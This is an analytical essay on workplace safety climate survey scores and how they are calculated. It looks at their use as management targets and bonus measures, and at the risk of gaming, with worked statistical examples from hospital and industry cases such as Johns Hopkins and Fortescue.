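# Safety Climate Scores as Management Targets and the Risk of Gaming

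## What a safety climate score measures

A safety climate score summarises employees' survey answers about how seriously the people around them take safety at work. Staff mark how far they agree with each of a short list of statements about their ward, crew or plant, and an analyst turns the answers into an average or a percentage. Employers value the score because they can have it before anyone gets hurt. Many use it to find problems, and some also set managers a score to reach. Setting a target creates a difficulty because the employees whose opinions make up the score work for the managers who need it to rise.

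Safety climate is narrower than safety culture, although many people use the two terms as synonyms. Safety culture is the shared assumptions and habits that govern how an organisation deals with danger, while safety climate is employees' shared perceptions, at a given time, of the priority safety has at work. O'Neill, Wolfe and Holley (2015), in *Performance Measurement, Incentives and Organisational Culture*, repeat earlier writers' comparison of culture to an organisation's personality and climate to its mood. A questionnaire can record climate. To study culture, researchers have to interview people, watch them work and collect the stories they tell, and they still bring their own biases. A "safety culture score" from a staff survey is therefore a climate score. Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, note that numerous studies of safety culture also rely on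 climate questionnaires.

Climate surveys go back to 1980, when the psychologist Dov Zohar published a 40-item questionnaire he had tested in 20 Israeli industrial companies. Judge, Mosher and Simpson, in *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate*, credit him with the first formal definition, "a summary of molar perceptions that employees share about their work environment", where "molar" means taken as a whole. Zohar found that workers in the same company tended to agree, and that inspectors judged safety programmes more effective in companies with a higher climate level, which gave him an outside check on the questionnaire.

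No standard questionnaire has emerged since, so two firms' "safety climate scores" can measure rather different things. Griffin and Curcuruto cite reviews that found more than fifty different variables or themes in use, though management's commitment to safety, safety procedures and training recur. The choice of statements matters. In slides for an occupational health symposium, Zohar (2019) reported that a scale written for one line of work explained 21% of the variation in safety behaviour, compared with 10% for a generic scale.

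### From answers to a percentage

The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire, which hospitals in many countries use, shows how a safety climate score is calculated. It derives from a survey of airline crews (Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues, 2006, *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*). Its Norwegian version has seven statements on safety climate, each answered on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The analyst converts each answer to points, so that 1 becomes 0, 2 becomes 25, and so on up to 100 (Brubakk, Svendsen and colleagues, 2021, *Hospital work environments affect the patient safety climate*). Negatively worded statements are scored in reverse, so that more points always mean a better climate. Here are four of the seven statements, with invented answers from one nurse.

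| Statement | Nurse's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| I would feel safe being treated here as a patient | Agree (4) | 75 |
| Medical errors are handled appropriately in this unit | Agree (4) | 75 |
| I receive appropriate feedback about my performance | Neutral (3) | 50 |
| In this unit, it is difficult to discuss errors (negatively worded) | Strongly disagree (1) | 100 |

Her points add up to 300, and the mean over four statements is 75. That is her individual score.

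The unit's score can be the mean of all the individual scores, but hospitals more often report the percentage positive because managers find it easier to read. *The safety attitudes questionnaire in Chinese*, a study of Beijing hospitals, defines this as the percentage of valid respondents who score 75 or more. Someone who answers "agree" to every item scores 75. The Beijing researchers treated 80% or more as a strength and anything under 60% as an area to improve. Brubakk and colleagues called a unit's climate "mature" if more than 60% of its staff were positive.

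The average unit in the Norwegian study had 26 employees, and about 61% of staff replied in 2012, which would give a typical unit about 16 respondents. Nine positive respondents out of 16 make 56%, and ten make 63%, so one person's answers, or chance, can move the unit above the threshold. Brubakk and colleagues also define a positive respondent inconsistently, in one place as someone who scores above 75 and in another as someone who scores 75 or higher. The nurse in the table is positive only under the second definition.

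The percentage positive and the mean also both lose information about a unit. If one person's score rises from 25 to 50, her views have changed considerably, but the percentage positive stays the same. A mean of 75 can come from a ward where everybody scores 75, or from one where half the staff score 100 and the other half 50. The staff on the second ward hardly share a perception, which is why O'Neill and colleagues want employers to report how far respondents agree as well as the overall result.

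Averages over a whole organisation hide even more, because safety climate is specific to each ward or crew. A hospital-wide score can look respectable while a few wards are in serious trouble. Sexton and colleagues surveyed 10,843 staff in 203 clinical areas in the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. Overall, one in five said they found it difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care, but the share ranged from none of the staff in some areas to half in others.

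### Before the harm or after it

Safety managers divide their measures into lagging and leading indicators. Lagging indicators, such as injury rates, measure harm that has already happened. Leading indicators measure conditions that people believe come before harm. Managers usually class climate scores as leading indicators, which accounts for much of their appeal.

Safety climate scores correlate with later injuries, and O'Neill and colleagues describe the relationship as stable across countries and industries. But they also report a 2010 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which past injuries predicted climate more strongly than climate predicted future injuries, and in which the relationship weakened as time passed after the survey. People who have seen a colleague hurt rate their workplace's safety lower, so a low score partly reflects past injuries.

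In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) tested whether safety climate scores were related to both earlier and later incidents at one multinational manufacturer. They matched survey answers from 7,728 employees at 62 sites with each site's record of fires, environmental releases and property damage, but not injuries, in the year before the survey and the year after. The significant correlations were modest, mostly around −0.3 to −0.4, and about as strong for the year before as for the year after. The evidence for them is thin. Only three of the twelve survey statements had any significant correlations, chiefly the one about routine housekeeping. The study contains 288 correlations in all, so chance alone would make about 14 of them significant at the usual 5% threshold, and Payne and colleagues found 15. All 15 have the expected sign, which counts in their favour. A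 company could reasonably use scores like these to choose which site to visit first, but not to forecast a particular site's accidents.

### Four uses of the same number

How far people can rely on a score also depends on who sees it and what consequences it has. The ward in the example could use the same questionnaire in four ways.

In private diagnosis, the head nurse and her staff use the score to find out what is wrong. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* gives this as the usual reason for measuring climate, describing the purpose as "opportunities for enquiry or change". Sexton and colleagues suggest joint rounds for doctors and nurses where teamwork scores are poor, and visits from senior leaders where safety climate is poor. A nurse has reason to report that errors are hard to discuss, since the complaint may lead to a remedy. The report is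 a little uncomfortable for the head nurse, but she has no reason to want a flattering score, since it would not help her find problems.

The score becomes a tracked indicator when management repeats the survey and compares the results. Sexton and colleagues name Johns Hopkins Hospital, Ascension Health and the Memorial Hermann system as organisations that ran the questionnaire every year and compared each clinical area with others and with its own past results. The nurse now knows whether anything came of last year's complaint, and she answers with that in mind. The head nurse has no formal stake, but her superiors can see when her ward's score falls, and she will want to have an explanation ready. She may also start to notice which statements lower the score.

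A score becomes a target when someone is expected to reach a certain value and faces a consequence for reaching or missing it. Zohar himself recommends most of this. His slides propose a monthly ten-item survey of a random sample of more than 20% of employees in each unit, with feedback to managers and climate goals for each unit. Such a goal becomes a full target once a manager's bonus, appraisal or promotion depends on it. The nurse's answer then helps or harms her boss as well as describing the ward. If she likes her boss or shares in the bonus, she has something to lose by being candid. If she has a grievance, she can use a low mark to pursue it. The head nurse now wants 63% rather than 56% for its own sake. She can get there by making errors easier to discuss, but that is slow, and it is no longer the only way to satisfy her superiors. O'Neill and colleagues ask anyone designing such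 a scheme, "Are the incentives counterproductive to honesty in reporting?"

The last use is as a governance signal, which a board, regulator, client or rating body relies on to judge an organisation from outside the work. Norway's Directorate of Health applied the 60% rule in its national reports on patient safety culture in 2012 and 2014. After the 2005 disaster at BP's Texas City refinery, an independent review panel surveyed staff at the company's US refineries. Outside scrutiny again changes the interests of people inside the organisation. A hospital's chief executive who sets a target for wards wants to know whether a ward's score is accurate. When a regulator judges the whole hospital by its score, the chief executive and the head nurse both gain from a high one, and the nurse may worry that a low one would harm her employer's reputation or put her job at risk.

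An employer can change how it uses the scores without changing the questionnaire, even after staff have submitted their answers. After experiencing this once, staff may well answer the next survey as if the highest stakes applied, whatever the employer promises in the covering letter.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and gaming

Economists and social scientists encountered the general problem long before safety managers did. In the early 1970s, central banks began using the money supply to guide policy. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had had the steadiest relationship to national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Charles Goodhart, later a chief adviser to the Bank of England, remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that any pattern observed in past statistics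 "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. Most people now know the law in a more sweeping version, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the name covers several distinct kinds of failure.

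For climate scores, the regularity at risk is their modest correlation with later harm. Researchers found that correlation when little depended on the answers, and it may not hold once bonuses depend on them. Goodhart adds that the people who set targets also want to show success, and may ignore manipulation they notice.

The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from the evaluation of social programmes. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, Campbell (1979) wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is meant to monitor. The claim about distortion goes beyond Goodhart. In one of Campbell's examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' test gains, and the contractors taught the answers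 to the test questions, which made the scores meaningless and the teaching worse.

Campbell also expected that once opinion surveys decided the fate of local services, there would be exaggerated complaints and campaigns to make people answer in a particular way, much like ballot-box stuffing. He thought surveys would remain useful if researchers could develop safeguards, and he recommended leaving out questions about supervisors' efficiency. Management's commitment to safety, however, is a standard theme of climate surveys. Goodhart and Campbell offer no way to calculate how large a bonus would spoil a score, or how quickly, and for climate surveys only evidence from climate surveys can settle that.

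Gaming is deliberate action that improves a measure without improving what people use it to judge. A head nurse who tells her staff, on the morning of the survey, that a poor result will cost the ward money is gaming the score. An earned rise is an increase in the climate score that reflects a real change in how people handle safety. A managed rise is one without a matching change, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Successful gaming produces a managed rise, but so can luck or the departure of the ward's two unhappiest nurses. A rise can be partly earned and partly managed.

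In the Norwegian hospitals, it is hard to tell from the scores alone which units improved their safety climate. Between 2012 and 2014, 172 of the 970 units that Brubakk and colleagues followed rose above the 60% threshold, while 129 fell below it. Units whose staff had reported open discussion of errors and good follow-up of incidents in 2011 were more likely to rise above it, as one would expect if some of the rises reflected real improvement. But those reports came from another staff survey, and they explained only about 5% of the variation in which units crossed the threshold. Some of the 172 may have changed how they dealt with errors, and others may have crossed because one more respondent answered favourably than last time.

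## How firms turned the score into an indicator, a goal and a bonus measure

Employers took up climate surveys mainly because they had grown dissatisfied with injury rates. Injuries are rare in most workplaces, so the rate for one site or crew depends heavily on luck. The Campbell Institute's *Practical Guide to Leading Indicators* (2015) reports that Honeywell's building services business had 54 recordable injuries (roughly, those that need more than first aid) in 2013. Its employees also filed over 82,000 safety observations that year, about eight each, which implies a workforce of around 10,000. At that injury rate, a branch with 100 employees would have about one recordable injury every two years. Its manager could have a perfect record one year and a poor one the next without doing anything differently.

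Injury rates also fall when employees stop reporting injuries, and a bonus for a low rate gives them a reason to stop. SHRM, an American association of human resources managers, reports in *Tying Safety Performance to Incentive Pay Can Backfire* that federal officials issued guidance on the problem in 2012. A rule that took effect at the end of 2016 prohibited employers from discouraging injury reporting.

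Safety specialists had begun looking for other measures well before that. *Leading Measures* (Blair and O'Toole, 2010) quotes ANSI Z10, the 2005 American standard on safety management, which warns that employers who use only injury rates may come under pressure to "manage the numbers" instead of improving how they work. The standard recommends adding leading indicators. Its examples are mostly things a firm can look up in its records, such as near misses, completed maintenance and training. Climate surveys were another possible indicator, and they suited small sites because 100 employees can supply 100 sets of answers whether or not anyone gets hurt.

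North Sea oil operators were among the early users of safety climate scores. After the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people, researchers surveyed offshore crews about safety, and during the 1990s operators began comparing the results between installations. This made the scores more useful to managers, because a manager who learns that 70% of her staff answered positively cannot tell whether that is good without knowing the results elsewhere.

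American hospitals could later compare their scores on a large scale. *Composite-level Comparative Results*, a table from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, covers about 380 of them. On management support for patient safety, the median hospital had 70% positive answers, a quarter of hospitals had 64% or less, and a quarter had 77% or more. The table shows an executive at the median hospital that another seven points would put it in the top quarter, but not whether the hospitals there harm fewer patients.

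By 2017 regular safety culture surveys were normal in American hospitals, according to their chief executives. *The CEO's Role in Driving Patient Safety Outcomes* (American College of Healthcare Executives, 2018) reports answers from 364 hospital chief executives. 83% said their hospitals surveyed staff about safety culture at least every 18 months, and 86% said they used the answers to focus improvements. Only 35% of the chief executives who received the questionnaire replied, and those who took safety surveys seriously were probably more likely to reply. Most of the hospitals (87%) also had safety goals for individual units, but these could concern infections or falls instead of safety climate, so the figures do not show how many hospitals had made a climate score a goal, as Johns Hopkins did.

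### The case for judging managers by the score

Blair and O'Toole, two American professors of safety, want leading indicators to make up at least 80% of a firm's safety measures. They also want firms to include these indicators in the evaluations of employees, supervisors and managers, because "what gets measured and rewarded, gets done". They class climate surveys as leading indicators, and the first subject they list for new metrics is management's commitment to safety "as perceived by employees". They do not explicitly propose a bonus for a climate score, but a firm that followed all of their advice would judge its managers partly by what their subordinates say about them.

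Their most striking example of the principle is a large American brewery that scored safety out of 100. Individual participation in activities such as safety meetings and audits counted for 60 points, team participation for 20, compliance training for 5 and injury rates for 15. Although training carried only five points, the share of the 2,000 employees who took part in it rose from about 39% to more than 99%. The brewery later had several runs of over a million working hours without a lost-time injury. There was no comparison site, so nobody can say how much of that came from the scorecard.

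The brewery's 100 points did not include a climate score, which limits what we can conclude from the example. Employees earn training points by attending training, but managers who need a better climate score have to change what other people think of them, or at least how those people answer the survey.

Blair and O'Toole also argue that surveys predict injuries. They cite O'Toole's 2002 research, which found that injury rates tended to be lower in firms where managers, supervisors and workers gave similar answers. As with the correlations Payne and colleagues found, the causation could be reversed, since a series of injuries may well divide workers from managers.

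The advocates make a stronger case when they argue that surveys give workers' views more weight. As O'Neill and colleagues point out, senior managers in large, decentralised firms know less about daily operations than the local managers they supervise. A survey lets senior managers hear from workers without going through the plant manager. Blair and O'Toole add that firms must address employees' perceptions even when those perceptions are mistaken, because they are real to the people who hold them. A plant manager will find it harder to dismiss a complaint about broken guards if it lowers his evaluation.

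Rewarding the score might improve the climate directly. O'Neill and colleagues quote the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who held that leaders influence culture through what they pay attention to, including what they "measure, control, reward". On this view, employees who see managers rewarded for a good safety climate will conclude that the firm cares about safety, though they could also conclude that it cares about the survey. O'Neill and colleagues want climate results to supplement, not replace, other measures of safety.

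In *Forest for the Trees*, an article for the trade magazine ISHN, Cianfrocco (2021) warns against targets but recommends one for safety climate. He begins with Goodhart's law and an imaginary executive who pays customer support staff a bonus for cutting average call length by 10%. The calls get shorter, but the support does not necessarily improve. He argues that targets for injuries or the number of inspections fail in the same way, so firms should aim instead for "an increase in our safety culture survey score". They would track near-miss reports, attendance at safety meetings and closed action items to check their progress.

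Cianfrocco compares targeting a climate score to dieting to lower cholesterol rather than weight. People who aim to lose weight can dehydrate themselves before they step on the scales, while people who aim to lower their cholesterol have to look after their health more generally. But a patient can't improve a cholesterol result by asking the laboratory staff for a better one, whereas a manager can ask workers to give favourable survey answers. Cianfrocco also defines a target as the overall objective and a measure as the metric that tracks it, so by his own definitions he has turned a measure, the survey score, into a target. He is probably right that a climate score is harder to raise with a single shortcut than a count of inspections, since it depends on many things managers do. But he offers no evidence that the score is "directly correlated" with safer work, as he states, or that any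 such correlation would hold once bonuses depended on the score.

### What large firms put on their scorecards

The Campbell Institute has probably done more than any other body to record which leading indicators large firms use. It is part of the National Safety Council, an American non-profit, and is not named after the psychologist behind Campbell's law. It published four papers on the subject between 2013 and 2019, and the *Practical Guide* was the second. For that paper, fifteen safety executives from member firms met in October 2013 to list possible indicators. Each had ten ticks to distribute among the ones they thought most important, and working groups then compiled definitions and metrics for the favourites.

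The catalogue includes the "safety perception survey", another name for a climate survey, and classes it among the indicators that a company can add up from single sites to the whole firm. It lists five kinds of metric:

- the number and frequency of surveys
- the percentage of employees polled
- the response rate
- the percentage of positive or negative results
- the gap between employees' and managers' answers.

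The first three indicators record only whether the company ran a survey and whether people replied. A company could do well on all three even if its employees were highly critical of its safety. The Campbell Institute recommends no particular metric and notes that not all of its members use every indicator in the catalogue.

One of its case studies describes how an indicator became a target. Cummins, an engine manufacturer, collected twelve months of data on several indicators and calculated how each correlated with the company's injury rate. Training hours had a very strong correlation of −0.86, so Cummins set "aggressive targets" for training. With only a year of data, the two could correlate strongly just because training hours happened to rise while injuries fell for some other reason. Cummins did investigate further, and concluded that training in risk assessment and job safety analysis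 accounted for most of the relationship. It also reviews its indicators every six months and considers dropping those that no longer work. A company could set a safety climate target in the same way, but it would be relying on a much weaker correlation.

Managers can respond quickly to a score, as Fluor, an engineering and construction company, found after it revised its safety audit in 2012. In the first six months, the lowest marks were for "management in action", meaning managers' visible involvement in safety. Corporate safety staff reported this to the executives and listed what managers should do, such as walking the site every week and joining a crew's planning session twice a week. Six months later the category had the highest marks in the audit. Managers may well have spent more time with crews, as Fluor believes, and that would be a real gain, but the marks may also have risen because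 managers had been told what was expected of them.

USG, which makes building materials, deliberately kept the stakes lower. Teams from other plants audit each site and discuss their report with the site manager. The safety department sees the scores, but the company does not publish them internally or use them to rank plants.

For the Campbell Institute's latest paper on the subject, *The Challenge of Safety Metrics* (2025), safety leaders from logistics, aviation and manufacturing discussed the indicators they use. The paper lists 17 kinds, from overtime to ergonomic risk scores. The list includes employee engagement surveys but not safety climate surveys. Engagement surveys ask how committed people feel to their work and employer, and people can feel committed to a firm that takes serious safety risks.

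The paper's main example is DSM-Firmenich, a company formed by a merger, which chose three indicators for all its sites: progress in introducing ten life-saving rules, safety observations per employee, and the share of safety actions completed on time, with a target of 95%. The company wanted indicators that it could measure reliably in the data systems of both predecessor firms. All three count actions that people at a site take and log, so head office can check them more directly than it could check an opinion. The discussions involved only some of the Institute's members, so they cannot show how common climate scores are elsewhere, but they suggest that some firms with a strong interest in leading indicators have chosen indicators other than climate scores.

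### What companies have paid for

Fortescue, an Australian iron ore company, has come close to paying executives for a climate score. In the year to June 2022, "people and culture" accounted for 20% of the annual bonus of its chief executive, chief financial officer and chief operating officer. The company measured this through its Safety and Culture Survey and the board's own assessment, and set four targets (Fortescue, 2022).

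| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey participation | Over 90% | 95% |
| Net promoter score | Over +31 | +34 |
| Share of employees who are women | Over 21% | 21.5% |
| Share of employees who are Indigenous (Pilbara operations) | Over 14% | 15% |

None of these is a climate score. The participation rate is the share of people who filled in the survey, regardless of their answers. A net promoter score is usually calculated by asking people whether they would recommend an organisation, then subtracting the percentage of critics from the percentage of enthusiasts. Fortescue treats it as a sign of employee engagement.

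The company calls its bonus targets "stretch" targets and in principle pays nothing for a near miss. The executives met all four, so they earned the full 20%. For the chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, whose maximum bonus was A$2.34 million, that part was worth about A$468,000, half of it in shares valued at their price at the start of the year. The participation target was not very demanding. According to Fortescue's *FY21 Sustainability Report*, 99% of the workforce had taken part in the survey the year before. The company recorded the target as exceeded even though participation fell by four points.

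An employee died in an incident at one of Fortescue's mining hubs in September 2021. The company withheld the 12% of the bonus that depended on injury measures, even though the injury rate had met its target, but it left the people and culture part unchanged. The pay report attributes the year's awards partly to "improvements in safety culture and employee engagement", and it displays the 95% participation rate under the heading "culture". A shareholder reading quickly could easily mistake this response rate for an assessment of how the company handles danger.

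Fortescue has since developed a Leading Safety Index, which combines more than 55 metrics. It reported a value of 140.5 for the year to June 2025, against an internal target of 100, and Fortescue's *June 2026 Quarterly Production Report* (2026) gives 172 for the following year. Because the index is a composite and not a climate score, an outsider cannot tell from the total alone whether employees' views of safety have improved.

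Other companies' bonus plans use similar language to reward different things. Martin Marietta's *Proxy Statement* (2020) lists "continue to drive a world-class safety culture" among the chief executive's goals for 2019. The goal contains no survey score and leaves the board to interpret it. He received $2.9 million against a target of about $1.48 million, but his goals also included profitability and cash flow, so the payment cannot be attributed to safety culture. ARTC, the Australian Rail Track Corporation, gave staff engagement a weight of 5% in its chief executive's 2017 bonus. Safety had 15%, which depended on injury rates and breaches of rail safety rules. Some companies still use injury rates despite dissatisfaction with them. Ovintiv's *Sustainability-Linked Compensation* shows that the North American oil and gas producer used one in its 2024 bonus scorecard.

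Many hospitals run safety climate surveys, but the hospital bonus schemes that journalists have described reward other things. Wilson (2007), in *Hospital safety records, CEO pay increasingly linked*, reported that the bonus of Jeff Selberg, who ran three hospitals in Colorado, depended on mortality and on complications such as infections and falls. At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, safety goals determined about a third of chief executive Paul Levy's bonus. Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital CEO bonuses linked to safety* puts the whole bonus at $195,000, so about $65,000 depended on those goals. One of the goals was more hand washing, which the hospital estimated from the soap and cleanser it used each week. The chair of its board conceded that this was "not an adequate measure".

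The counts differ even for hospital safety goals in general. Fierce Healthcare says that roughly half of American hospital chief executives had to meet such goals to earn their full bonus. Relias Media's *Financial Incentives Need More Quality-Based Measures* reports a study of 63 hospital groups in which only 29% measured specific safety factors such as falls and medication errors. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement told Wilson that it had no hard data.

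Nobody appears to have counted how many employers pay managers for climate scores. The closest figures come from Britain's largest listed companies, the FTSE 100, and cover much broader categories. The CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, cites an analysis in which 34% of these companies used some employee measure in their chief executive's performance pay, typically with a weight of 5.9%. PwC's *Paying well by paying for good* found environmental, social or governance measures in 37% of FTSE 100 annual bonuses, with an average weight of 15%. PwC's "social" category included health and safety, diversity and employee engagement. Climate scores make up an unknown share of these measures, if they are included at all.

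Public documents are also unlikely to reveal the kind of scheme that Blair and O'Toole recommend. Listed companies have to publish the pay of their directors and top executives, but not the appraisals of the plant managers, ward managers or crew supervisors whose units receive separate climate scores. An employer could base part of those appraisals on the score without anyone outside the firm knowing.

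## Setting a target and reading the change in scores

Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore is the best documented case of a climate target. In *Assessing and improving safety culture throughout an academic medical centre*, Paine, Rosenstein and colleagues (2010) followed 144 of the hospital's units from 2006 to 2008. The hospital asked each unit's managers either to reach a safety climate score of at least 60% positive or to raise it by at least 10 points. It set the same goal for teamwork climate, which the same questionnaire measures. Paine and colleagues, who worked at Johns Hopkins, concede that these figures are "somewhat arbitrary".

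The survey was good by the standards of the field, with at least 75% of staff replying every year. Pronovost and Sexton (2005), who both later worked on the Johns Hopkins study, advise caution in *Assessing safety culture* with any result based on a response rate below 60%. Scores rose each year.

| Safety climate | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average percentage positive across units | 61.0 | 64.6 | 69.4 |
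| Units that met the goal | 79 (55%) | 96 (67%) | 118 (82%) |

The bottom row exaggerates the improvement somewhat. In 2006 the hospital had no earlier hospital-wide survey for comparison, so the 79 units were those at 60% or above. By 2008 a unit could also qualify with a 10-point gain, even if it was still well below 60%. Paine and colleagues do not report how many of the 118 qualified only through the gain. Insurance Journal, a trade publication, reported the study's 55% and 82% figures but described the goal as 60% positive and did not mention the 10-point alternative.

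Paine and colleagues report no bonus, penalty or effect on appraisals for units that missed the goal. Staff from the patient safety office reviewed the results with every unit, and the hospital encouraged units with low scores to join an improvement programme with a coach and a senior executive. These consequences are mild, so the study is a poor guide to what happens when pay depends on the score. Some hospitals had already gone further. Pronovost and Sexton wrote in 2005 that it was "not uncommon" for hospital leaders to hold managers accountable for culture scores, often with bonuses, and they worried that enthusiasm for measurement was outpacing the science. They did not say how many hospitals did this.

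### What changed on the wards

The improvement programme, the Comprehensive Unit-based Safety Program (CUSP), gave units a routine for finding and fixing hazards. Staff learned some safety science, worked with an executive who could get problems solved, and investigated one mistake a month. Paine and colleagues describe an intensive care unit where a doctor fitting a temporary pacing wire at night picked up a catheter of the wrong size. Air entered the patient's bloodstream, but the patient recovered. A senior nurse said the same thing had been happening for 20 years. The nurses taped matching catheters together, and within a month the unit had ready-made kits. If a nurse on that unit then agreed more strongly that staff learn from errors, her answer would help raise the unit's score because of a real improvement.

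The hospital also made changes that affected everyone. Staff reported more than 10,000 events a year through an electronic system, and the hospital ran safety training across departments, published a newsletter about past mistakes and gave its trustees regular figures on infections and hand hygiene. Because so many efforts ran at the same time, Paine and colleagues could not attribute the higher scores to any one of them.

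### Why the low-scoring units gained more

The 79 units that started at or above 60% gained an average of 0.2 points over the two years, while the 65 that started below 60% gained 18.3. Teamwork climate followed the same pattern, with gains of 0.5 and 16.2 points.

The hospital may have helped the weaker units most, as it intended. But it had introduced CUSP in only a little over 30 units (the paper's list of measures gives "more than 30"), and some of those had volunteered before the hospital began to steer low-scoring units towards it. CUSP therefore probably did not reach most of the 65. The hospital-wide measures reached all 65, but also the 79 units that hardly moved. Strong units may have had less to gain from these measures, and a unit that already scored 90% could not have risen by 18 points.

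Staff in the weaker units may instead have given more favourable answers because their units had missed the goal, with or without a manager's encouragement. Paine and colleagues acknowledge that respondents "may have answered falsely to feign improvement". The size of the gain makes this somewhat less likely to be the whole explanation. Because of the 10-point alternative, no unit needed more than 10 points to satisfy the hospital, and a unit at 55% needed only five. The average gain was 18.3 points, far more than any unit needed, although nobody can control a ward's answers precisely enough to produce only the required gain.

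Regression to the mean would produce a similar split even if nobody had singled out the weaker units for help or pressure. A unit's score reflects its lasting climate and also temporary influences, such as who replied and whether the ward had just had a bad week. Many of the units below 60% in 2006 had been unlucky that year, and many of those above 60% had been lucky. Such luck seldom repeats in full, so the low group tends to rise at the next survey and the high group tends to fall. An improvement across the whole hospital can cancel the fall in the high group and add to the rise in the low one.

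An example with assumed values shows roughly how large the effect could be. Suppose the units' scores in 2006 followed a bell curve with a mean of 61 and a standard deviation of 18 points, so that about two-thirds of units scored between 43 and 79. Suppose also that every unit's underlying score rose by 8.4 points, the average rise at Johns Hopkins, and that the correlation between units' 2006 and 2008 scores was 0.4. A unit 10 points below average in 2006 would then, on average, be 4 points below average in 2008.

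Under these assumptions, the units below 60% start about 15 points below the mean. They keep 0.4 of that deficit, or 6 points, so they end up at 69.4 − 6 = 63.4. The same calculation for the other units gives the second row.

| Starting score | Average in 2006 (assumed) | Average in 2008 (expected) | Expected gain | Gain at Johns Hopkins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 46.0 | 63.4 | 17.4 | 18.3 |
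| 60% or above | 74.7 | 74.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The match is this close partly because 0.4 is a convenient choice of correlation. As a rough check, Paine and colleagues' test statistic for the overall rise (t = −6.02) implies that the changes in individual units had a standard deviation of about 16.7 points (8.36 ÷ 6.02 × √144). The illustration implies 19.7 (18 × √(2 × 0.6)). A correlation of 0.57 would reduce that to 16.7 and make the expected gains 14.8 and 2.5. Regression to the mean would then explain about 12 of the 18 points that separate the two groups, and real help or managed answers would have to explain the rest.

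That estimate also depends on the assumed spread of scores. Regression explains about 15 of the 18 points if the starting standard deviation is 15, and about 11 if it is 20. Evidence from elsewhere does not settle which is right for Johns Hopkins. *Safety climate, safety climate strength, and length of stay in the NICU* reports a standard deviation of 11.7 among 44 neonatal intensive care units, but these were all the same kind of ward. Pronovost and Sexton found scores from 0% to 100% among 49 work units in one hospital. The spread of the changes does look ordinary. In figures from AHRQ, the American agency behind the hospital comparison table, changes among 302 adult intensive care units had standard deviations of roughly 14 to 18 points on the themes of a different questionnaire, although the average scores changed by at most six points.

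The number of units whose scores fell could help show how much of the change was luck, but Paine and colleagues' wording is ambiguous. They write that the score "decreased by 9.53 points in 17 of 144 units", and mention new managers, building work and new computer systems as likely reasons. This could mean that scores fell in only 17 units, by an average of 9.53 points. Luck would then look less important, because a bell curve with the reported average and spread would have scores falling in about 44 units. It could also mean that scores fell by at least 9.53 points in 17 units. The bell curve would have about 20 such units, which is close to the reported 17.

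Regression to the mean cannot explain the average rise of 8.4 points across all 144 units, because that average includes units that had scored high by chance as well as those that had scored low. Sampling error is not a good explanation either, since the 95% interval for the rise runs from about 5.6 to 11.1 points. The cause of the hospital-wide rise could have been safer work, more favourable answers about the same work, or familiarity with the survey. Over half of respondents in 2007 and 2008 had taken the survey before, compared with a third in 2006.

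Stress recognition was the only theme that did not rise significantly and the only one that no intervention targeted. Paine and colleagues take this as support for a real improvement in the other themes. But staff who wanted their ward to look good would also have had little reason to change their answers about stress. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence from outside the survey, such as whether units fixed the hazards their staff reported. Paine and colleagues did not try to link the scores to patient outcomes because they knew of no valid outcome measure that covered a whole hospital.

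They also had no comparison group, and scores can move considerably without any programme. In the randomised trial *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, senior managers visited some units to discuss safety. In the control units, which had no visits, the percentage positive fell from 64.6% to 56.5%, although the mean score fell by only about one point out of 100, evidently because many nurses had been close to the cut-off for a positive score. In a more recent trial of a programme for primary care nurses, *Promoting Positive Nursing Practice Environments* (2026), the control group began lower and rose from 3.42 to 3.57, while the group that took part slipped from 3.57 to 3.51. Without a comparison group, a rise like the control group's could be mistaken for the effect of a programme.

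### How often luck meets a target

A single unit's chance of meeting a target by luck depends largely on how many people reply. Suppose a ward's true figure is 55%, meaning that each respondent has a 55% chance of being positive, and 20 people reply. The ward meets a 60% target if at least 12 of them are positive. The probability of this is the sum of C(20, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(20−k) for every k from 12 to 20, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 20. It comes to 41%. With the same number of replies, a ward whose true figure is 65%, above the target, misses it 24% of the time.

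The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of replies. In every row the ward's true figure is 55% in both years, so any apparent improvement is luck.

| Replies | Chance of reaching 60% | Chance of a gain of 10 points or more | 95% margin on one year's score | Gain needed to stand out from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 41% | ±31 points | 44 points |
| 20 | 41% | 32% | ±22 points | 31 points |
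| 40 | 32% | 22% | ±15 points | 22 points |
| 100 | 18% | 9% | ±10 points | 14 points |

Johns Hopkins analysed any unit with at least 10 eligible staff and a 60% response rate, so a unit could be included with only six replies. In a unit with ten or fewer replies, one more positive respondent raises the score by at least 10 points, which is enough to meet the goal.

The 10-point alternative helps very weak units most. A ward with 20 replies and a true figure of 40% has a 6% chance of reaching 60% by luck and a 31% chance of appearing to gain 10 points. Allowing either route also increases the number of units that pass. In the illustration above, if no unit had improved, the share meeting the goal would have risen from 52% in the first year, when only the 60% route was open, to about 59% in the second. The change of rule could therefore account for around seven points of the 27-point difference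 between 55% and 82%.

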